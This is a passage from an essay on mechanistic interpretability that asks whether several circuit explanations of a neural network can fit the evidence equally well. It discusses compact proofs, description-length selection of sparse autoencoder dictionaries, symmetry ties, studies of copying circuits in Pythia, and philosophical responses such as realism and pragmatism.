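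| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking triples of numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two of the three paths through the network | 28.3% | 2 million |

Using a little understanding of the model cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the proven bound by less than five percentage points. Further simplification weakened the bound much more, because the simplified descriptions left out small effects that the proof then had to treat as harmful.

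Gross and colleagues identify these leftovers as the main obstacle to larger proofs. The network's attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and that product is close to a very simple matrix. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error estimate orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a correct account of a large network might have no compact proof.

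*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses a different bottleneck, the need to write a proof by hand for each network and task. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder uses one set of features for many layers. The paper describes how to turn any crosscoder into a proof, in principle, by tracking the error from layer to layer. At each layer, the method multiplies the bound on the earlier error by the most that the layer could amplify it, then adds a new error. If each of 12 layers could triple an error, a bound of 0.001 on the error in the activations entering the first layer would grow to about 531.

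In the paper's tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. So as of June 2026, researchers had used compact proofs to compare rival accounts only in very small networks.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem of choice. A researcher decides how many features the dictionary should contain, and different sizes give different features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. If L of the D features are active, and the strength of each takes B bits, describing one activation vector takes at most about

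L × (B + log₂ D) bits

A typical autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per feature strength, takes 1,405 bits to describe the model's 768 activations. Sending them raw would take 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one feature was ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it. The formula gives about 2,006. The typical autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by much less, and it reproduces only 93% of the variance, whereas the other two methods lose nothing.

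The comparison also omits the bits needed to store the dictionary, which matter little with enough data. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits, and the saving over raw activations offsets this after roughly 39,000 tokens. The dictionary of all possible texts would never save as many bits as it takes to store.

Description length is a better measure than the number of active features alone, which would favour that absurd dictionary. It also discourages needless splitting of features. Suppose two features are each active 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or three entries for only the first, only the second, and both.

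| How often both are active | Description | Average active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% (independent) | Three features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | Three features | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, but it shortens the description only when the features often occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that had the same error on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used features that resemble pen strokes. Larger dictionaries tended to memorise whole digits, and smaller ones produced fragments.

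Later work suggests that this formula is better at settling a dictionary's size than its contents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M several times from different random starts. With about 32 active features, the dictionaries from different runs had an average consistency of 0.82 for one common design and 0.78 for another, where 1 means identical features. Within each design, the runs had the same number of active features and virtually the same error, so the formula gives them all the same length and provides no basis for choosing between their features. A more exact code would probably find small differences, but nothing suggests that the shortest of several near-equal dictionaries is the one the network uses.

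The winner of a comparison can also lose to a type of dictionary that the comparison left out. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) grouped directions into blocks that switch on together and applied them to DINOv3, a vision model. The blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested, and the best blocks had two to four directions. Duhem's argument against crucial experiments applies here too, because beating every known rival doesn't show that no better one exists.

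### A tie that no criterion can break

In the examples so far, the rivals differed in ways that a good measure might detect. In the two-pathway network, nodes A and B each copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. A short proof shows that the rival accounts of this network don't differ in any such way.

Let S(N, C) be a criterion's score for circuit C in network N. The criterion does not depend on labels if renaming the nodes in both the network and the circuit never changes the score. Let s be the renaming that swaps A and B.

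1. A and B have the same input, compute the same function and affect the output in the same way, so s(N) = N.
2. The swap turns one circuit into the other, so s({A}) = {B}.
3. Therefore S(N, {B}) = S(s(N), s({A})) = S(N, {A}).

The last step holds for any criterion that doesn't depend on labels, whether it is based on the number of parts, bits or computing time. A rule that doesn't depend on labels and always selects a single circuit must select one that the swap leaves unchanged, which can only be {A, B} or the empty circuit.

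A researcher could break the tie with a language that gives node A a shorter name than node B, but she could just as well have given B the shorter name. She could also test interventions on A and none on B. The two circuits would then get different scores, but only because of her choice of tests.

Training starts from random weights, so two components of a real network are almost never exact copies and will usually differ on a simplicity criterion, though the difference may not mean much. Chen and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits, which overlap little, differ by 131 edges, or almost 2,000 bits at 15 bits per edge. But other runs of the same search produced smaller circuits on average, so the ranking seems to depend partly on luck.

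Méloux and colleagues likewise found that preferring sparse circuits still left many candidates in their toy networks. Counting parts also cannot separate the 24 interpretations they printed of a single XOR circuit, because all 24 describe the same parts.

### How much error is a component worth?

Simplicity can also favour the wrong circuit. When circuits are judged only by their outputs, it favours {A} or {B} over {A, B}, but only {A, B} stays accurate under interventions. In GPT-2, it would favour Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit, which probably relies on a method that the intact model doesn't use.

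*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit equally well, each with its own remedy. If the evidence is thin, it helps to restrict the admissible explanations, for example by requiring them to be minimal. If the network really contains several sufficient pathways, it helps to test it further, usually with more targeted interventions. Requiring minimality is the wrong remedy in the second case because it discards a real pathway.

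A natural compromise is to add a penalty of λ per component to the loss. With the five equally weighted queries used earlier, the losses were 0 for {A, B}, 0.2 for {A} and for {B}, and 0.7 for the empty circuit, so the totals are 2λ, 0.2 + λ and 0.7.

| λ | {A, B} | {A} or {B} | Empty | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | {A, B} |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | {A} and {B} tie |
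| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Empty |

{A, B} wins when λ is below 0.2, because 2λ is then less than 0.2 + λ. {A} and {B} tie for the win when λ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Above 0.5, 0.2 + λ exceeds 0.7, and the best-scoring explanation is that no node matters. Nothing in the network determines λ, so someone who prefers one of these answers can always find a penalty that produces it.

The lower threshold also depends on the weight given to the interventions. If the query without an intervention has weight w, and the four interventions share the rest equally, {A, B} is selected only when λ is below 0.25 × (1 − w). A penalty of 0.1 therefore selects {A, B} when w is 0.2, as above, but not when w is 0.9. The upper threshold stays at 0.5 for any w.

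Description length gives a way to weigh a circuit's size against its errors, but the balance depends on the number of tests. Suppose that leaving an edge out of a GPT-2 circuit causes an error in one test out of 1,000 and that the circuit otherwise makes none. Recording those errors takes about 0.011 bits per test and naming the edge takes 15 bits, so after roughly 1,300 tests the description is shorter with the edge included. With enough tests, the shortest description would include nearly every edge that has any effect, and therefore most of the network. A researcher who wants a small circuit needs another reason to stop adding edges, such as a stated tolerance for error or a limit on what people can follow.

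Compact proofs avoid part of this problem in the two-pathway network. A proof based on {A} has to allow for the worst value of B. A makes the output right when the input is 1, but a bad value of B would make the output wrong when the input is 0, so the proof guarantees only 50% accuracy if both inputs are equally common. A proof based on {B} also guarantees 50%, while one based on {A, B} guarantees 100%. The {A, B} proof takes slightly more computation, though, and someone still has to decide whether the better bound justifies the extra computation.

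### The rivals that simplicity removes

Simplicity is most useful for ruling out circuit accounts with components that make no difference to any accepted test. Any criterion that penalises extra components favours the same account without them, whatever the size of the penalty.

It also works against patched accounts, which survive contrary evidence by listing exceptions, because description length charges for every exception that no rule predicts.

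Accounts that are loosely mapped to the network, such as those that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks, lose if the criterion penalises the mapping. Compact proofs penalise it because the program must use computation to check the mapping and because its bound concerns the real network. An account therefore gains nothing from a mapping that works out the answer itself.

Some of the remaining accounts are interchangeable, like {A} and {B}, and no criterion that ignores labels can separate them. Others differ so little in length that changing the gates, code or random seed reverses their order, as with the two formulas for XOR. Others trade size against accuracy, and these can be ranked only after someone decides how heavily to penalise errors.

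## Are the surviving accounts rivals, and does it matter?

Some circuit accounts both fit the experimental results and meet any reasonable simplicity criterion. This is a problem only if they differ in a way that matters. They may differ in wording, location or the computation itself.

Two accounts can differ only in wording, as with the two XOR formulas, where the only difference was which state of a neuron to call 1. Anyone who knows the convention can translate one account into the other, including its predictions about interventions, so no experiment could favour one over the other.

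Accounts that place the same computation in different parts of the network differ in substance. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} share an algorithm, since both describe a node that copies the input, but they imply different results when a researcher sets A to 0.

Accounts can also attribute different computations to a network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give the example of checking whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. A network could sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, ..., 10. It could also look for duplicates, because a list without any must contain all ten numbers. Both methods give the right answer on every list, but their intermediate steps have little in common.

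### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used a copying task to test whether circuits with few edges in common compute different things. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth. They made four sets of words, from rare to common in the models' training text, and a control set that mixed all four in natural proportions. They then ran ACDC three times on each set for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

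The choice of words explained very little of the difference between the circuits, even though they looked specialised. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different sets overlapped by 36.6% on average, and repeating the search on fresh sequences from the same set gave an overlap of only 38.5%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by circuits from all five sets, added the edges found with only one set, and measured how much accuracy improved on each set. If the edges found only with rare words did something special for rare words, they should improve accuracy most on rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own set and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. The lowest percentage for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than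 0.03.

The edges common to all five sets were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But adding the edges that occurred with at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Counting only the edges found in every circuit can therefore make a shared mechanism look much smaller than it is. The small common core that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 may understate the shared mechanism in the same way.

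The composition of the core also suggests a single computation. Models usually copy with induction heads, which attend from the current position to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with this attention pattern were in the core shared by all five sets.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, replacing the running sum at the last position with its value from a sequence in another set and checking whether the model then gave that sequence's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the running sum probably contains the answer in nearly finished form. Two quite different ways of finding a word could pass this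 test if they represented the word in the same format.

The transfer tests have a similar weakness, because averages can hide differences. Pythia-1.4B circuits from the two rarer sets scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common sets scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That is plausible. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Even so, a researcher who used only common words would have found a circuit that lacks something the model needs for rare ones.

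They also tried to explain away the small advantage (0.016 to 0.029) that the added edges had on their own set. It disappeared under zero ablation, which they take as a sign that resampling produced it. But under zero ablation the added edges raised accuracy by less than 0.005 in the three largest models, so there was hardly any room for an advantage to appear.

A finding of "no difference" also means little unless the tests can detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers disrupted copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The circuits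 found by the usual search overlapped by 21% between the two rules, compared with 79% between repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the tests can detect different computations, at least when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLPs. The control did not include the harder case of two copying methods that both rely on attention.

Lenient scoring can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and the edges that distinguish one circuit from another then hardly affect the score. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Under this rule, the core common to all five sets scored about 97% in Pythia-1.4B. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the core's own edges, it scored 12%, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

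The study gives good evidence that the circuits for this task share most of one copying mechanism, but it does not determine why the rest varies. The search may be unstable, the same computation may have several minimal circuits, or the model may contain independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results support the first two explanations and leave the third open.

### Comparing computations without describing them

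Under Sun and Toneva's general definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sorting and duplicate-finding are not equivalent, because some networks sort without looking for duplicates. For approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure how far every possible implementation of each interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest of these distances as the distance between the interpretations.

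The definition works only if someone first fixes the level of detail. If any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation, because both implement the one-step account "turn the input into the right answer". Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence without a fixed level reduces to agreement on outputs. At the opposite extreme, an account that specifies every weight fits only one network. Whether two accounts are rivals therefore depends partly on how much detail the question requires. For example, the copying models settled on their answers later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the network's depth, than for common ones, at 61% to 72%. If the account includes timing, the two computations differ.

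Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva propose a test called Congruity, which compares two models without describing what either computes. The researcher first finds components that do not matter for the task and alters them, which produces variants of each model that should have the same interpretation as the original. She then checks whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other. She makes this comparison once for each model in each of n rounds. If s is the number of times that a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

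1 − |s/n − 1|

Over ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 20 and the score is 0. If this is true only half the time, s is 10 and the score is 1, because the activations provide no evidence of two separate interpretations. But the score is also 1 if the first model is always closer to its own variant and the second never is, which could happen if the second model's variants differ widely from one another. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this.

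Sun and Toneva checked the test on the list task. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting or finding duplicates, and produced 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

They also applied it to indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of different sizes use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and either difference could make their activations dissimilar even if the algorithm were the same. A better test would compare two models from one family with different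 algorithms, or two from different families with the same algorithm.

Congruity would be most useful for extending an explanation from a small model to a large one. It is less useful for choosing between explanations that fit one model equally well, because a high score means that two models probably compute the answer in the same way, but doesn't show which explanation of that computation is right.

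### When do equivalent circuits arise?

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, looks for the conditions that produce such ties. It describes small networks of various sizes, trained with various methods on Boolean tasks such as XOR. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits.

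That last result suggests that many tied accounts of easy tasks differ in where they place the computation, not in what the computation is. It also fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more logic gates had fewer accounts per gate. Interpretability researchers often choose easy tasks because they are tractable, but a unique circuit may be least likely on these tasks.

Increasing size has a different effect across separate networks. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* covers 3,400 networks and reports that larger ones trained on the same task resembled one another more in their outputs, activity and weights. The two effects are compatible, since large networks may tend to arrive at similar solutions, each with many redundant parts. A researcher could then be fairly confident about the algorithm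 but unable to say which circuit carries it out.

### Realists and their critics

Scientific realists would say that at most one of several incompatible accounts is true, and that a tie means the evidence is not yet good enough. Their best argument here is that a network is a definite object. In the transformers with two rules, disabling attention heads or MLPs showed which parts each rule needed, before anyone searched for a circuit. Realists can also explain why an account would work on unfamiliar inputs. A true account should work there, whereas a false one that fitted the old inputs would do so only by luck. To account for redundancy in the two-pathway network, realists can say that {A} and {B} are both incomplete and that {A, B} is true.

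The main objection is that better evidence may keep leaving something undecided, as a series of posts on small networks illustrates. In *how far can observation take us*, outputs alone could not single out a subcircuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests went further than observation or simple intervention but left it unclear which edges belonged to the circuit. In some cases, such as the cut between 0 and 1 in the XOR networks, there may be no fact to discover.

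Structural realists make a more modest claim. Poincaré argued that when scientists change their minds about what exists, certain relations survive in their equations. Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat identifiability similarly, as a question of which structure stays the same across all the explanations that fit. For the copying task, this would mean believing in the mechanism that most of the circuits share and suspending judgement about the other edges. But Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if any mapping between them is allowed, so a structural realist must still say which mappings count.

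### Usefulness without truth

Pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey judged ideas by their practical consequences. If two accounts lead to the same predictions and the same interventions, a pragmatist sees no reason to choose between them. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this view for interpretability in 2025. They recommend judging research by its results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success on them would help with an ultimate goal. The best argument for this is that failure at a useful task is easy to recognise, while internal scores can mislead. For example, an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately and sparsely without having found anything the model uses.

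Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) that fail on new kinds of text. A pragmatist can fairly reply that the proxy should have included such inputs, but she then needs to know which inputs to add. The most informative ones are those for which rival accounts make different predictions, so even a pragmatist has reason to keep track of these accounts.

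According to constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe. Research on BERT shows why this caution is appealing. A linear probe could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, which seemed to show that BERT uses this information. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes relied on, BERT's ability to predict words barely changed. Someone who had accepted the probe as a good instrument, without believing that it showed how BERT works, would have had nothing to retract. Such caution seems rare in published papers. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

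However, constructive empiricism depends on a boundary between the observable and the hidden, which is hard to draw in a neural network. If only outputs count as observable, the empiricist can accept a circuit that wrongly predicts the effect of every ablation. If activations and the results of interventions also count, an acceptable account must be right about all of them, and little remains hidden except the meaning of the labels. The position then differs from realism mainly over questions such as where 0 ends and 1 begins.

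### Reporting every account that fits

Another response is to publish every account that fits instead of choosing one. Joshi and colleagues recommend describing this set and saying what further evidence would narrow it. This is honest about the strength of the evidence and lets readers see which claims all the accounts share. Readers also need different amounts of precision for different tasks. According to Joshi and colleagues, someone who wants to sort activations into two classes can tolerate any mixture of the underlying variables that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations requires the right group of directions, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variable.

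One small XOR network already had about 45,500 circuit readings, so in practice a researcher studying a language model can publish only a sample of its readings, and that sample depends on her search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it can also remove a real pathway.

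Suppose a search of the two-pathway network returns {A} or {B} with equal probability. After three searches, a majority vote always keeps exactly one of the two nodes. In 75% of cases the searches find both, and the vote discards the one found less often. Keeping every node that any search found would avoid this, but it would also keep the noise. The chance of missing a pathway after n searches would then be 2^(1−n), which falls below 5% after six searches. Publishing how often each part appeared and which parts appeared together would be better than publishing only the vote or the full collection.

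### When tied accounts call for different actions

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer questions about medicines, and each prompt includes the medicine's leaflet. In every test so far, the leaflet has matched what the model learned in training. On one account, attention heads copy the maximum dose from the leaflet, while on a rival account, MLPs recall it from training. These are the same two routes as in the small transformers, and in these tests they produce the same answers.

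The manufacturer then lowers the maximum dose. If the model copies the dose from the leaflet, the hospital only has to replace the leaflet, but if the model recalls it, it will keep giving the old dose until someone edits its weights or retrains it. What to monitor also depends on which account is right. On the copying account, a warning should appear when the heads stop attending to the leaflet, whereas on the recall account their attention is irrelevant.

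A disagreement about location alone has narrower consequences. If two accounts differ only in which heads do the copying, choosing between them doesn't change the advice about the leaflet. The choice does matter to an engineer who wants to stop the model from copying, for instance because it also copies private details from patients' records. If she disables the heads in one account and the heads in the other can do the same job, the copying will continue.

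| What the accounts disagree about | Replace the leaflet? | Which part to disable? | Which part to monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Same advice | Same advice | Same advice |
| Location | Same advice | Different advice | Different advice |
| Computation | Different advice | Different advice | Different advice |

The hospital can sometimes act without knowing which account is true. Let p be the probability that the model copies, and suppose that retraining is a loss of 1 unit and a wrong dose is a loss of 100. Replacing only the leaflet has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p). Replacing it and retraining has a loss of 1, if retraining works. Doing both is better if p is below 0.99. Similarly, the engineer can disable both groups of heads if the model doesn't need them for anything else.

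A direct test may be easier still. The hospital could give the model a leaflet with an altered dose and see which number it outputs. If the model outputs the altered dose, it copied on that prompt, but it may not copy on every prompt. In the small transformers, changing a single word at the start of the prompt switched the network from copying to recall. The hospital should therefore repeat the test with the kinds of prompt it has seen least, such as very long leaflets or leaflets in another language.
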